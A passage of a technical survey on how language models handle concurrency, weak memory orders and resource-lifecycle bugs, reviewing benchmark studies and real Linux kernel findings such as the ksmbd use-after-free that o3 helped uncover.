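Under a weaker rule called partial store order, a thread's writes to different variables can reach memory out of program order. Thread 1's write to y may arrive first, then both of thread 2's writes, and finally thread 1's write to x. The program then ends with x equal to 2 and y equal to 3, although no interleaving of the four statements gives that result.

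Jain and Purandare (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs*, gave this test to five models. Mistral Large 2 answered that if x is 2 then y must be 1, which holds under sequential consistency but not under the weaker rule in the question. GPT-4o answered that atomic operations rule the result out. The variables were atomic, which prevents a data race, but the code specified the weakest ordering. GPT-4o seems to have treated the word "atomic" as a surface cue for safety. GPT-4 correctly answered that the result was possible but didn't give an order of events that leads to it.

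The paper's summary credits the best models with a "robust understanding" of concurrency under sequential consistency and reports serious trouble under weaker orders. The scores show less of a contrast. These are the percentages of correct answers when the researchers asked whether a program's final check could fail:

| | Sequential consistency, 34 programs | Weaker orders, 25 litmus tests |
|---|---|---|
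| GPT-4 | 71 | 72 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 71 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59 | 52 |

GPT-3.5 answered "it can fail" every time, which scores 59% in the first column. Only Mistral Large 2 did clearly worse under the weaker orders. GPT-4o reported a data race in all of the same 34 programs, although only eight had one, so its recall was perfect but its accuracy was 24%. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy, at 76%.

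The models' explanations are better evidence that they have trouble with weak memory orders. Jain and Purandare read every answer and found that no model produced an execution that reordered two writes from the same thread. The models could state the reordering rule in general terms, but when they applied it to a program, their explanations relied on the order between threads instead.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. About 16 months later, the best models in Bayer and colleagues' test caught more than 90% of the races in programs from the same competition, with few false alarms. We can't tell from that test whether models have improved as much on litmus tests.

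### Proving that a race is real

A model can reach a correct verdict through a wrong argument, as the audit of use-after-free reports showed. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) prevents this by requiring a proof with every bug report. To prove a bug, the model chooses which thread moves next, one step at a time, until the program reaches the fault. The proof assistant Rocq checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is impossible. For the counter in OrderFeed, such a proof would run thread A until just before its store and thread B until just before its load. It would stop there because the two accesses can then happen in either order.

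In July 2026, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a guide to the method and 34 OCaml programs of 4 to 44 lines, each containing a race, which they had translated from a public collection. The model had to find the race in each program and prove it. It succeeded with all 34 in all three runs, at an average cost of 43 cents.

The team also ran each program 100 times under ThreadSanitizer, a tool that detects races while a program runs. It reported no race in three of the 34 programs. In one of these, two passes of a parallel loop write to the same place in memory, but the library's default settings put both passes in the same batch, so they never run at the same time. They could with smaller batches, and the model's proof covers that case because it relies on the library's guarantees rather than its default behavior.

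Claude Opus 5.5 also proved the existence of bugs that the researchers had planted in shared data structures. The paper opens with such a bug. To add an item to a shared stack, a thread should read the current list, build a longer one and install it only if the list hasn't changed in the meantime. In the faulty version, the thread checks against a fresh copy of the list instead of the one it read at the start. If another thread has added an item in between, the check still passes and that item is lost. On the researchers' computer, a test often needed more than a thousand runs to trigger the bug.

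These proofs are strong evidence that models can reason beyond nearby code, at least for programs this short. The model had to follow several threads through a specific interleaving, and a proof based on a familiar-looking pattern would have failed the check.

The experiment doesn't measure how well the model would review code, though, because Moine and colleagues told it that every program was faulty. They therefore couldn't test whether it would raise false alarms or miss bugs it wasn't expecting. The collection of racy programs is well known and may have been in the model's training data. The method also assumes sequential consistency, so it can't prove faults like the one in the litmus test.

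In a further trial, the researchers gave an agent no such hint and asked it to look for bugs in Saturn, a published OCaml library of concurrent data structures. The agent found two that nobody had reported and proved that both were real. One produces a wrong size count in about one of every 20,000 runs of a test written to trigger it.

GPT-5 did much worse when Sultan and colleagues asked it to justify its verdicts on whether programs terminate. It gave a valid description of the endless run for only 41% of the programs it had correctly identified as able to run forever. It had to write each description in one attempt and in a demanding format, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 could submit steps to Rocq and correct any that Rocq rejected. The difference in results may be due as much to that feedback as to the newer model.

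### Writing concurrent programs

Models also write a growing share of concurrent code, and we can judge it by the same standards. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 43 problems based on a Java concurrency textbook and 72 reworded variants. In a typical problem, the model must write a cache or a counter that several threads can share.

Because a faulty program can pass many test runs, the researchers used Java PathFinder, a tool that runs a program under one thread schedule after another. To keep this manageable, they limited the threads and loops in each problem, as well as the length and time of the search. A program passed if it compiled and the tool found nothing wrong. These are the percentages of the 115 problems that some of the models solved:

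| | On the first try | In at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 62 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 6 | 20 |

The second column is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is right, which is the hard part with concurrent code. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

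Most of the failures were unrelated to threads. Of 2,645 first attempts by all the models, 1,279 didn't compile, while the tool found race conditions in 77 and deadlocks in 68. Of GPT-5's 115 programs, six had race conditions and two had deadlocks, about 7% in total. Claude Opus 4.1's score may be too low because the tool broke down or ran out of resources in 15 cases, which the researchers counted as failures. If all 15 programs were correct, its score would be 81%.

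Some of the deadlocks may really be lifecycle faults. The paper prints the tool's report on one, which shows two pool threads waiting for their next task. Idle pool threads always wait like this, and they wait forever if the program never shuts the pool down. The program probably broke the rule that whoever opens a pool must close it. OrderFeed breaks the same kind of rule with its connection.

Another 23 programs ran on a single thread even though the task demanded several. Of these, 19 contained code designed for use by many threads, but the main method never started any. In the printed example, a vehicle tracker stores its data in a ConcurrentHashMap, a Java class made for sharing data between threads, but only one thread uses it. Huang and colleagues also read 115 of the programs that had passed and found nine of them wrong. In one, each thread created its own copy of an object that the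 threads were supposed to share, so no race was possible and the tool reported none. These programs look concurrent but don't behave that way, as the surface-cue claim would predict, although they are a small minority.

The study also shows that resemblance to a correct answer is a poor way to grade concurrent code. The researchers scored each program with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely two pieces of code match. Zephyr 7B, which solved 3% of the problems, got a higher average score than Llama 3.3 70B, which solved half of them.

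### Bugs in generated Java

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, looked at ordinary programming tasks instead of exercises in concurrency. Five models wrote Java solutions to 4,442 tasks, and the researchers checked them with SonarQube, a static analyser made by their employer, Sonar. These are the shares of each model's bugs that involved threads or unreleased resources, with my estimate of how often they occurred:

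| | Threads (% of bugs) | Resources (% of bugs) | Lines of code per thread bug | Lines of code per resource bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 | 15.1 | 9,000 | 5,800 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.4 | 8.4 | 57,000 | 9,800 |
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 7.4 | 30,000 | 7,000 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 1.3 | 12.9 | 39,000 | 3,800 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 2.8 | 9.7 | 17,000 | 5,000 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest share of resource bugs, but Llama 3.2 had more of them relative to the amount of code it wrote. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most thread bugs by either measure. It may handle threads badly, or it may just use them more often and so have more chances to make mistakes. The study doesn't report how much of the code was concurrent. It also counts only the bugs that SonarQube can detect, so the true rates are probably higher.

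Sabra and colleagues suggest that models leak resources because "resource lifecycle management is a non-local problem", and that concurrency is rare in training data. They didn't test either explanation. The first also fits poorly with the rule behind many of these reports, because a reader can usually check it within the method that opens the resource. The rule tells programmers to use try-with-resources or to close the resource in a "finally" block. Claude Sonnet 4 broke it 54 times and Llama 3.2 50 times.

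## What goes wrong when a rule depends on other methods, files or unstated contracts?

Competition programs are self-contained, so a missing file can't explain a model's mistakes on them. In a real project, the method under review may depend on a caller in another file or on a contract that isn't written down in any file. A model can then miss a fault for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

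### Missing code, unused code and unwritten contracts

Suppose a model reviews OrderFeed and doesn't report that the database connection stays open when load() throws an exception.

- **Missing code.** The model never received the calling code, which skips stop() after an exception. To test this explanation, we would ask the question with and without the caller's file. The version without it should contain an unrelated file of the same length, because longer inputs can lower accuracy by themselves.
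- **Unused code.** The prompt contained the caller, but it had no effect on the answer. Here we would keep both files in the prompt and edit only the caller, so that it calls stop() in a "finally" block, which runs even after an exception. A model that uses the caller should then change its verdict.
- **Unwritten contract.** No file contains the fact that the model needs. For example, readAll() might belong to a library that the project has only in compiled form, so that nobody can read whether it closes the connection. Here we would leave the code alone and add a sentence that states the contract. A control prompt should mention readAll() without describing its behaviour, because the name alone shows the model where to look.

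With agents, code missing from the model's context is harder to distinguish from code the model has but doesn't use, because the agent can access every file but the model first has to work out which one it needs.

### Stating the rule

The best evidence on unwritten contracts comes from *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the observation that programmers repeatedly misuse the same functions. The Linux function pm_runtime_get_sync() adds one to a usage count even when it fails, whereas most similar functions do so only when they succeed. Programmers who expect the usual convention don't lower the count after a failure. Earlier research traced more than ninety bugs to this function, although the kernel calls it only a few hundred times.

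The BugStone system starts from a single bug fix. A model turns the fix into a one-sentence rule, such as "check whether this call failed before using its result". A simple program then finds every call to the same function, and the model judges whether each one breaks the rule.

The researchers tested this on 80 rules and 770 fixes from the Linux kernel. Each fix supplies a faulty function and its repaired version, and a model gets credit only if it flags the first and passes the second. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. These are the percentages that models got right when the prompt contained only the function, and when it also stated the rule:

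| | Function only | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 8B | 16.8 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama 4 | 17.3 | 79.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.1 | 80.8 |
| o4-mini | 37.3 | 83.1 |

Without the rule, Llama 4 flagged 83% of the faulty functions and about 72% of the repaired ones. With the rule, it flagged 86% of the faulty functions and about 7% of the repaired ones. The code was the same both times, so missing code can't explain the change.

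The contract probably doesn't account for all of it either. The rule also names a function and a kind of fault, which narrows the search. Wu and colleagues didn't try a prompt that named the function alone. The function-only prompt asks about bugs in general, so a model that reports another real bug in a repaired function gets no credit for the pair.

Llama 4's results with the rule differ by the type of rule:

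| What the rule requires | Rules | Pairs | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a call failed before using its result | 34 | 194 | 85 |
| After a call succeeds, undo it on later error paths | 41 | 440 | 76 |
| Lower a usage count on every error path, even if the call failed | 3 | 117 | 79 |
| Use one combined call instead of two | 1 | 17 | 100 |
| Release memory with its own function, not the general one | 1 | 2 | 50 |

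The rules about error paths are lifecycle rules, while a reader can usually check a call's result within a few lines. This is a fairly clean test of the rule-gap claim because the model has the rule and nearly always has all the code it needs. Lifecycle rules were harder by only six to ten points, while Llama 4 gained 62 points from seeing the rule.

Most of the faults the model missed were in long functions, where it failed to check every error path or call. It also often lost track of linked conditions, such as a flag that decides both whether a function allocates memory and whether it must release it. In one false alarm, it reported a leak on an error path that comes before the allocation, when there is nothing to release. It also applied a rule about clk_prepare to a different function, clk_prepare_enable, apparently because the names are similar.

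Only a few misses required code from outside the function. This is weak evidence about real projects, because Wu and colleagues had left out fixes that involved concurrency design or complicated dependencies between functions.

They then ran 135 rules over the whole kernel. Of 148,664 pieces of code, the model flagged 22,568. The researchers checked 400 of these reports by hand and confirmed 246, or 62%, compared with 92% on the test set. The share was probably lower because only about a tenth of the kernel code was faulty, compared with half of the test set. The figures suggest that the model wrongly flagged about 7% of correct code in both cases, but the kernel had a higher proportion of correct code, so false alarms made up a much larger share of the reports.

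Even a confirmed violation isn't always a bug. The kernel function init_urbs breaks the one-sentence rule by not releasing its memory when it fails, but its callers release that memory. The rule omitted a second contract about which function is responsible for cleanup.

### Which functions allocate and release memory?

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* makes a similar comparison across whole projects. Its first version covered 222 known vulnerabilities and 385 warnings that the researchers inspected by hand. The revised version covers 265 vulnerabilities and 6,442 warnings from 24 live projects or parts of projects.

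A typical leak checker has rules specifying that malloc() allocates memory and free() releases it, but none for a project's own wrappers. In one Linux function from the study, dev_alloc_skb() allocates a network buffer, and an early return then leaks it. CodeQL missed the leak because its built-in rules don't treat dev_alloc_skb() as an allocator.

The researchers gave four tools a full list of the functions that allocate and release memory in each project, and changed nothing else. CodeQL was one of the tools. RepoAudit has a model trace paths from each allocation according to a fixed procedure. Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the percentages of known memory leaks that each tool found:

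| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 6 | 56 |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 48 |
| Codex | at least 42 | 90 |
| Claude Code | at least 48 | 96 |

The figures for the agents without the list are lower bounds, based on those agents gaining no more than RepoAudit. The figures for CodeQL and RepoAudit assume a set of 50 leaks, which fits the reported gains and misses.

CodeQL gained the most from the list, and it isn't a language model. Not knowing a project's contracts therefore handicaps any reviewer, and much of the difficulty comes from the problem itself. For the agents, however, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an unwritten contract, because they could have opened the source of dev_alloc_skb() and seen that it allocates memory. The list partly made up for code they had failed to find or use, and it also showed them where to start looking.

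Codex found almost twice as many leaks as RepoAudit with the same model and the same list. RepoAudit requires the model to describe paths in a fixed format, and its later steps often received incomplete or unreadable descriptions. So a poor score for a tool built on a model can reflect the tool's procedure more than the model's reasoning.

Some failures did come from the reasoning. One C function allocates a buffer and, 15 lines later, can return without releasing it. Claude Code called this path safe because of a release 46 lines further down, which the early return skips. Every relevant line was in the same function, so the model had the code it needed but didn't use it correctly. The release call acted as a surface cue, much like a safety check that does nothing.

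In the first version of the study, RepoAudit ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and missed 37 of 64 faults in C and C++, even with exact lists. The researchers attributed 11 of the misses to a failure to reason about thread interleavings and 13 to mistakes about control flow, such as nested branches.

Java programs have the same kind of problem with connections and files. The researchers tested several tools, including INFERROI, on 50 known resource leaks, the fault that OrderFeed has. INFERROI uses a model to identify which calls open and close a resource, then uses conventional analysis to look for paths that skip the closing call.

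| | Leaks found (of 50) | Warnings raised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 45 | 107 |
| Codex | 39 | 75 |
| INFERROI with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 161 |
| CodeQL | 5 | 10 |
| SpotBugs | 3 | 4 |

These results make it hard to argue that current models are generally blind to lifecycle rules. The leaks are public, so the models may have seen the fixes in training, but the researchers read the agents' sessions and found no sign that the agents relied on such knowledge. The extra warnings may not all be false alarms, because the study counted only leaks that were already known.

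### False alarms about code in other functions

The number of faults in the 24 live projects is unknown, so the researchers could measure only how many warnings were wrong. Codex raised 44 warnings, of which 9 were false, and Claude Code raised 131, of which 103 were false. The gap was wider for use-after-free, where all four of Codex's warnings were right and 19 of Claude Code's 20 were wrong. Codex made about 32 searches and other tool calls per warning and Claude Code about 21, which may explain part of the difference.

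Codex also labelled the warnings as true or false, including its own. That could bias the results, but the researchers checked up to five true and five false warnings by hand for each tool in each project, which would have covered all 44 of Codex's.

Claude Code mistakenly reported a leak in create_cache(), a function in Linux's memory code. The function allocates a cache and can fail later without releasing it, but when it fails, its caller, zs_create_pool(), jumps to a cleanup routine that eventually releases the cache. Nothing in create_cache() shows that its caller is responsible for the release, and the same function would leak if a different caller skipped the cleanup.

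The researchers blamed 20 of Claude Code's 103 false alarms (19%) on a failure to follow code across functions. The same failure accounted for 252 of 704 false alarms (36%) from CodeQL, the conventional tool. By this measure, reasoning only about nearby code was a bigger problem for CodeQL than for Claude Code.

More often, tools treated harmless code as dangerous. One model took a variable called "new" in a C program for a pointer to newly allocated memory and warned that it might be null. The name probably misled the model, because "new" is the keyword that allocates memory in C++, though not in C. Another model analysed two calls to the same function in the text editor Vim and matched one to the version for Windows and the other to the version for Haiku, a different operating system, although no build of Vim contains both.

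### When the definition doesn't help

Supplying the missing code doesn't always change a model's answer. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that ran on Google's Gemini models and could search and read a code base. They asked it whether two pieces of C++ code were equivalent, one that checked `session_input.has_value()` and one that checked `IsEmpty(session_input)`.

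The agent answered that the programs were equivalent, citing "common C++ programming patterns" in which an object has a value exactly when it isn't empty. That guess is reasonable but not safe, because an optional piece of text, for instance, can be present but blank. In this code base, the two functions were not opposites. The researchers then gave the agent both definitions, and it still said that the programs were equivalent. This is close to an ideal test of whether an agent fails because it lacks the relevant code or because it doesn't use the code it has. Here the agent didn't use the code it had, though this is only a single example.

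Sistla and colleagues call this kind of error an unwarranted assumption about library behaviour, and they describe two other kinds. A model may misunderstand what the code in front of it does. One loop continued while this condition held:

```c
str[i] != 0 && i < len
```

C evaluates the left side first, so if the search starts beyond the end of the string, the program reads outside the string before comparing i with len. In several runs, Gemini called the access safe because of that comparison.

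A model may also overlook a case. When asked whether x[index] was safe after a check that index was less than len, the agent sometimes answered yes without accounting for a negative index.

The agent, now running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, got eight of 20 questions about program equivalence wrong. In two, it called equivalent programs different because it hadn't fetched the code that showed they were the same. In the other six, it called different programs equivalent.

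One of the six involved a function that sets up a cache. The original stored the cache's size only after the memory allocation succeeded, and the new version stored it before the allocation. If the allocation fails, the two versions leave different sizes stored. The agent assumed that the caller would handle this, relying on an unstated contract. The researchers chose most of the questions to suit the formal checker they were testing, so eight out of 20 isn't a general error rate.

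The agent did much better when researchers gave it the trace of the failing run. On 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value, even the older Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a valid explanation in 88 of 100 attempts. In the paper's example, the value passes through five files. This suggests that models can reason beyond nearby code, but the trace had already shown the agent where to look.

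### A released lock

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, examine a use-after-free in Linux's Bluetooth code. In simplified form, the faulty function looked like this:

```c
1  lock_sock(sk);
2  if (sk->sk_state == BT_CONNECTED)
3      err = sco_send_frame(sk, msg, len);
4  else
5      err = -ENOTCONN;
6  release_sock(sk);
```

Here sk points to a socket, the object that represents the connection. The function takes the socket's lock, sends a message and releases the lock. While the function holds the lock, sco_send_frame() copies the message from the user's memory, and the socket can become invalid on that path. Line 6 then uses the socket without checking whether it is still valid. The official fix copies the message into a separate buffer before taking the lock.

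The researchers gave the faulty function to the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first by itself and then inside Codex and Claude Code with access to the whole repository. In three runs of each, the model always answered "safe", for essentially the same reason: release_sock() "merely releases a mutex and does not free memory". (A mutex is a lock.)

That statement is true but irrelevant, because the fault depends on whether the object is still valid when line 6 runs, not on whether line 6 frees it. The repaired function also ends by releasing the lock, so the same reason would apply to it and doesn't distinguish it from the faulty one.

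The model seems to have treated the familiar sequence of lock, work and unlock as evidence of safety. This sequence is a surface cue, because it looks the same whether or not line 3 can invalidate the object.

Missing code also partly explains the mistake, since these six lines don't show what sco_send_frame() does. But the agents could have opened that function. In a further test, the prompt listed line 3 as a possible invalidation and told the model not to dismiss such events, and the model gave the same reason again. It did have some grounds for doubt, since its task was to remove false candidates from an automatically generated list. All these runs used the same model, so they show only that one model repeated the mistake.

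Zhao and colleagues argue that models accept the first plausible reason to call code safe, and that this does the most harm with lifecycle faults. Their results on 801 functions, about half of them faulty, support the second point only in part. These are percentages for Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| | Faults caught | Reports that were right | All verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
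| Null pointer | 68 | 61 | 58 |
| Read outside a buffer | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| Write outside a buffer | 57 | 72 | 65 |
| Use-after-free | 44 | 84 | 71 |
| Double free | 21 | 92 | 61 |

The agent was no worse at telling faulty functions from safe ones when the fault involved an object's lifetime, and use-after-free has the best score in the last column, which measures this. The agent still found only a fifth of the double frees, compared with about two-thirds of the null-pointer faults. It reported lifetime faults only when it had strong evidence, but reported null pointers much more freely.

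The low recall is still a serious problem for a team that wants to catch every fault. But it may come from how readily the model flags code, which is easier to change than its ability to reason. Some models flag code much more readily. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged about half of the functions in which programmers had already fixed a use-after-free.

### Contracts between generated files

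A model that writes code has to follow the same contracts. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) took 60 tasks from ten open-source projects and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the code a total of 336 times. The researchers then looked for places where the new code didn't fit the project. For example, one file might return a field called `user_name` while another tries to read `username`.

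They found 67 such failures, and 65 of them passed the type checkers, tests and security scanners that projects normally rely on. The researchers also varied how much of the project the model could see:

| What the model received | Attempts | Undeclared settings | Mismatches between files | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 96 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Files from the same directory | 96 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
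| Ten similar files | 72 | 6 | 5 | 24 |
| The files relevant to the real solution | 72 | 0 | 4 | 18 |

The model stopped writing code that relied on undeclared settings once it had the relevant files, which fits missing code as the cause. Mismatches between files persisted, which suggests that the model had the relevant code but didn't use it. Each row has only four or five cases, so neither pattern is certain.

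The overall failure rate rose with more context, from about one in twelve attempts to one in three or four. This doesn't prove that context does harm. The increase came mainly from a category that includes missing files, incomplete data definitions and functions that are declared to return a value but sometimes don't. The last of these faults is visible within a single function, so it isn't a cross-file problem. The groups also differ, because GPT-4o alone attempted 24 of the tasks, and only with the two smallest amounts of context.

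The kind of task mattered more than the number of files. Tasks that cut across settings, data formats and request handling produced about 45 failures per 100 attempts, compared with 13 for other multi-file tasks and 16 for single-file tasks. GPT-4o produced all 18 mismatches between files, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced none. Both models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence of which contracts are easy to break than of how often current models break them.

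### Android

Direct tests of models on Android's lifecycle rules seem to be rare. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) is about models that write rules for a static analyser. *DynamicsLLM* (2026) describes a tool that uses models to generate runs of an app and looks for poor coding practices during them. Both tasks differ from reading an app's code and noticing that it opens a connection in onStart() but closes it only in onDestroy().

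Such a test would be easy to build but would need a slightly different design from the others. Google publishes the order in which Android calls these methods, so that order is very likely in models' training data. We could ask a model about the faulty app with and without telling it that Android may call onStart() several times before onDestroy(), and separately ask it for the order of the calls. If the model gives the right order but finds the leak only when told about the repeated calls, it has learned the contract but fails to apply it.

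## Can models find concurrency and lifetime bugs in large real systems?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro called the Bluetooth function safe, overlooking an object that could become invalid while the function was still using it. A year earlier, an older model had found a similar, previously unreported bug elsewhere in the Linux kernel. The security researcher Sean Heelan described that find in May 2025. He also published how often the model failed, which makes the find unusually good evidence against the claim that models reason only about nearby code.

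### A known bug as a test

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes auditing ksmbd, a server in the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. He had already found a use-after-free in it by hand, and he used that bug to test OpenAI's o3.

The server keeps a session for each logged-in user, with a pointer, `sess->user`, to an object that describes the user's account. The bug is in the code for Kerberos logins (Kerberos is a system for proving identity over a network). If the session is already valid, this code frees the old user object and calls another function that should supply a new one. That function can return without doing so, in which case later code uses the freed object. The programmers seem to have relied on an unwritten rule that the function would always replace the object, or that nothing would use the old one afterwards.

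To find the bug, a reader has to work out that the session can already be valid at that point, that the called function has a path that leaves the pointer unchanged, and that other code uses the pointer later. Heelan estimates that this requires reading at least 3,300 lines of code, although he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

He gave o3 those 3,300 lines, which consisted of the login command's handler, the functions it calls up to three levels deep, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. In the prompt, he described ksmbd, asked for use-after-free bugs, and urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools, so it couldn't open other files or run anything.

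Heelan asked the model the same question 100 times. It found the bug in eight runs, reported no bug in 66, and produced 28 reports that he counts as false. These figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off or some runs were counted twice. On these figures, 28 of the 36 bug reports (78%) were false.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the bug in three of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it in none. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this test, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in five.

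Someone who asked o3 only once would probably miss the bug. If each run has an independent 8% chance of success, 36 runs are enough for a 95% chance of finding it. Those runs would also produce about ten false reports, which somebody would have to read and reject.

### A bug that nobody had reported

Heelan then gave o3 the code for every SMB command, about 12,000 lines in all, and ran it another 100 times. It found the Kerberos bug in only one run. In the output of the other runs, he came across a report of a use-after-free that he hadn't known about, in the function that logs a user off. In simplified form, the function looked like this:

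```c
ksmbd_conn_wait_idle(conn);       // wait for requests on this connection
/* ... mark the session as expired ... */
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);  // release the user object
    sess->user = NULL;            // clear the pointer
}
```

SMB 3 lets two connections share one session. In o3's account, one thread is handling a request on the second connection, such as a file write. That thread has incremented the session's reference count, which keeps the session in memory, but the user object has no reference count. Meanwhile, another thread handles a logoff on the first connection. It waits only for the requests on its own connection to finish, then frees the user object, which the first thread may still be using.

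This is both a concurrency bug and a lifecycle bug, and little in the logoff function suggests it. The function waits until its connection is idle, checks that the object exists before freeing it, and clears the pointer afterwards. These steps make the code look safe, as did the useless checks and familiar locking sequences that misled models in other tests. To find the bug, o3 had to connect the logoff code with the code that starts other requests and notice that the wait covers only one of the two connections.

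The model had help finding the logoff bug, since it frees the same object as the Kerberos bug Heelan was testing for, and the prompt asked for use-after-free faults. A reader commented under Heelan's post that the similarity between the bugs made the discovery unsurprising. But the Kerberos bug can occur on a single thread and the logoff bug needs two, so a model that merely matched the pattern of the first bug would have had no reason to bring in a second connection. The model can't have memorised the answer either, since nobody had published the bug.

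### Why clearing the pointer fails

The new report also showed Heelan that his own repair of the Kerberos bug was inadequate. His patch, which Heelan (2025) submitted as *ksmbd: Fix dangling pointer in krb_authenticate*, dealt with the fact that the code freed the user object without clearing the pointer. He had proposed setting the pointer to NULL, the value for "no object", straight after the free. This is the obvious repair, and it removes the danger of old memory as long as only one thread uses the session. When a second connection shares the session, the steps can happen in this order:

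| Step | Thread on the first connection | Thread on the second connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frees the user object | |
| 2 | | Reads `sess->user`, which still holds the old address |
| 3 | Sets `sess->user` to NULL | |
| 4 | | Uses the freed object |

Clearing the session's pointer before freeing the object wouldn't help, because the second thread may already have copied the address. A correct fix has to ensure that no thread is still using the object when another thread frees it.

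Heelan noticed the problem because the logoff function was still faulty even though it already cleared the pointer. Heelan's patch, *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff* (2025), deletes the four lines that free the object and clear the pointer. The object then stays in memory until the server destroys the session, which it does only after every connection has finished using the session.

The kernel's maintainers added the logoff fix to the ksmbd code on 25 April 2025. On the same day, they copied Heelan's inadequate Kerberos patch into a stable version of Linux, so they had missed the mistake too. A second Kerberos fix soon followed, and Torvalds lists it next to the logoff fix in *Merge tag 'v6.15-rc4-ksmbd-server-fixes'*.

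Heelan then went back to o3's reports from the first test. Some recommended clearing the pointer, as he had, while others explained that a second connection would make that fix fail. The model received the same code in every run, so missing context can't explain why only some reports mentioned the second connection.

### Existence and rate

One confirmed discovery refutes the claim that models can't connect events in different threads, however many other runs failed. But it doesn't show how reliable models are. To know that, we need to measure over repeated runs how often a model finds a bug that is there and how often its reports are wrong.

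Heelan's 8% rate applies only to o3 on a single bug, when the prompt named the kind of fault and all the necessary code had been selected in advance. Estimating a rate for use-after-free bugs in general would require testing on many known bugs and on repaired versions of the same code, like those in the audit by Hu and colleagues. Heelan reports no such test.

Chance alone would produce a drop this large, from eight successes to one, only about one time in thirty. The drop fits the view that models use distant code less well as the input grows. However, the longer input also gave the model more code to suspect, including the logoff function. A run that reported the logoff bug but not the Kerberos bug would count as a failure in that comparison, even though it had found a real bug.

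Heelan estimates that the larger test produced about 50 useless reports for every useful one, so roughly 98% were noise. In reply to the critical comment, he compares models to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find one that makes it fail. If there is a reliable way to check the output, he argues, it doesn't matter that 99% of it is nonsense.

That is a good argument for someone who is looking for any bug in a large program and can repeat the search cheaply. It is less helpful to a programmer who needs to know whether a particular function is safe, because two-thirds of o3's runs on the Kerberos code reported no bug.

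### The surge of 2026

Newer models have since found far more kernel bugs. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (April 2026) reported that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had used Claude Code to find five vulnerabilities in Linux. One was a buffer overflow that had been in the kernel since 2003. At least one of the other four was a use-after-free, again in ksmbd. Carlini also had hundreds of possible crashes that nobody had checked, so we can't calculate what share of the findings were real bugs.

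The Linux kernel's maintainers used to receive two or three security bug reports a week. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), they now receive five to ten a day, and AI tools find most of the recent bugs. Many of these bugs are minor or affect obsolete drivers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". These figures concern code already in the kernel, while a separate AI system, Sashiko, reviews proposed changes.

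The largest single search took place in October 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automatic system that found 948 vulnerabilities in one run, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each of them allows someone with an ordinary account on a computer to take full control of it. Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*, gives the numbers at each stage:

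| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Places in the code chosen for inspection | 5,034 |
| Possible bugs found there | 2,308 |
| Bugs reproduced by running a test program | 1,724 |
| Working attacks that gained full control | 1,169 |
| Separate vulnerabilities after removing duplicates | 948 |

The code chosen for inspection came to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel. To confirm a bug, the system ran test programs in virtual machines with tools that detect memory errors. It reproduced 75% of the possible bugs in 30 hours. The other 584 may include real bugs, because the system lacked the time or the right conditions to test some of them fully.

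In Heelan's first test, only about 22% of o3's reports were correct. OpenAI's figure looks much better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better reasoning by the model, because o3 had to answer in one attempt without running anything, while OpenAI's agents worked in stages and could test suspected bugs.

Even a working attack doesn't prove that the system understood the bug. In an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks took control through a different bug from the one the agent was supposed to be testing. OpenAI then tightened the procedure. Without this change, the system would have credited agents with confirming bugs they hadn't reproduced, much as a benchmark that scores only verdicts gives credit for correct verdicts supported by wrong arguments.

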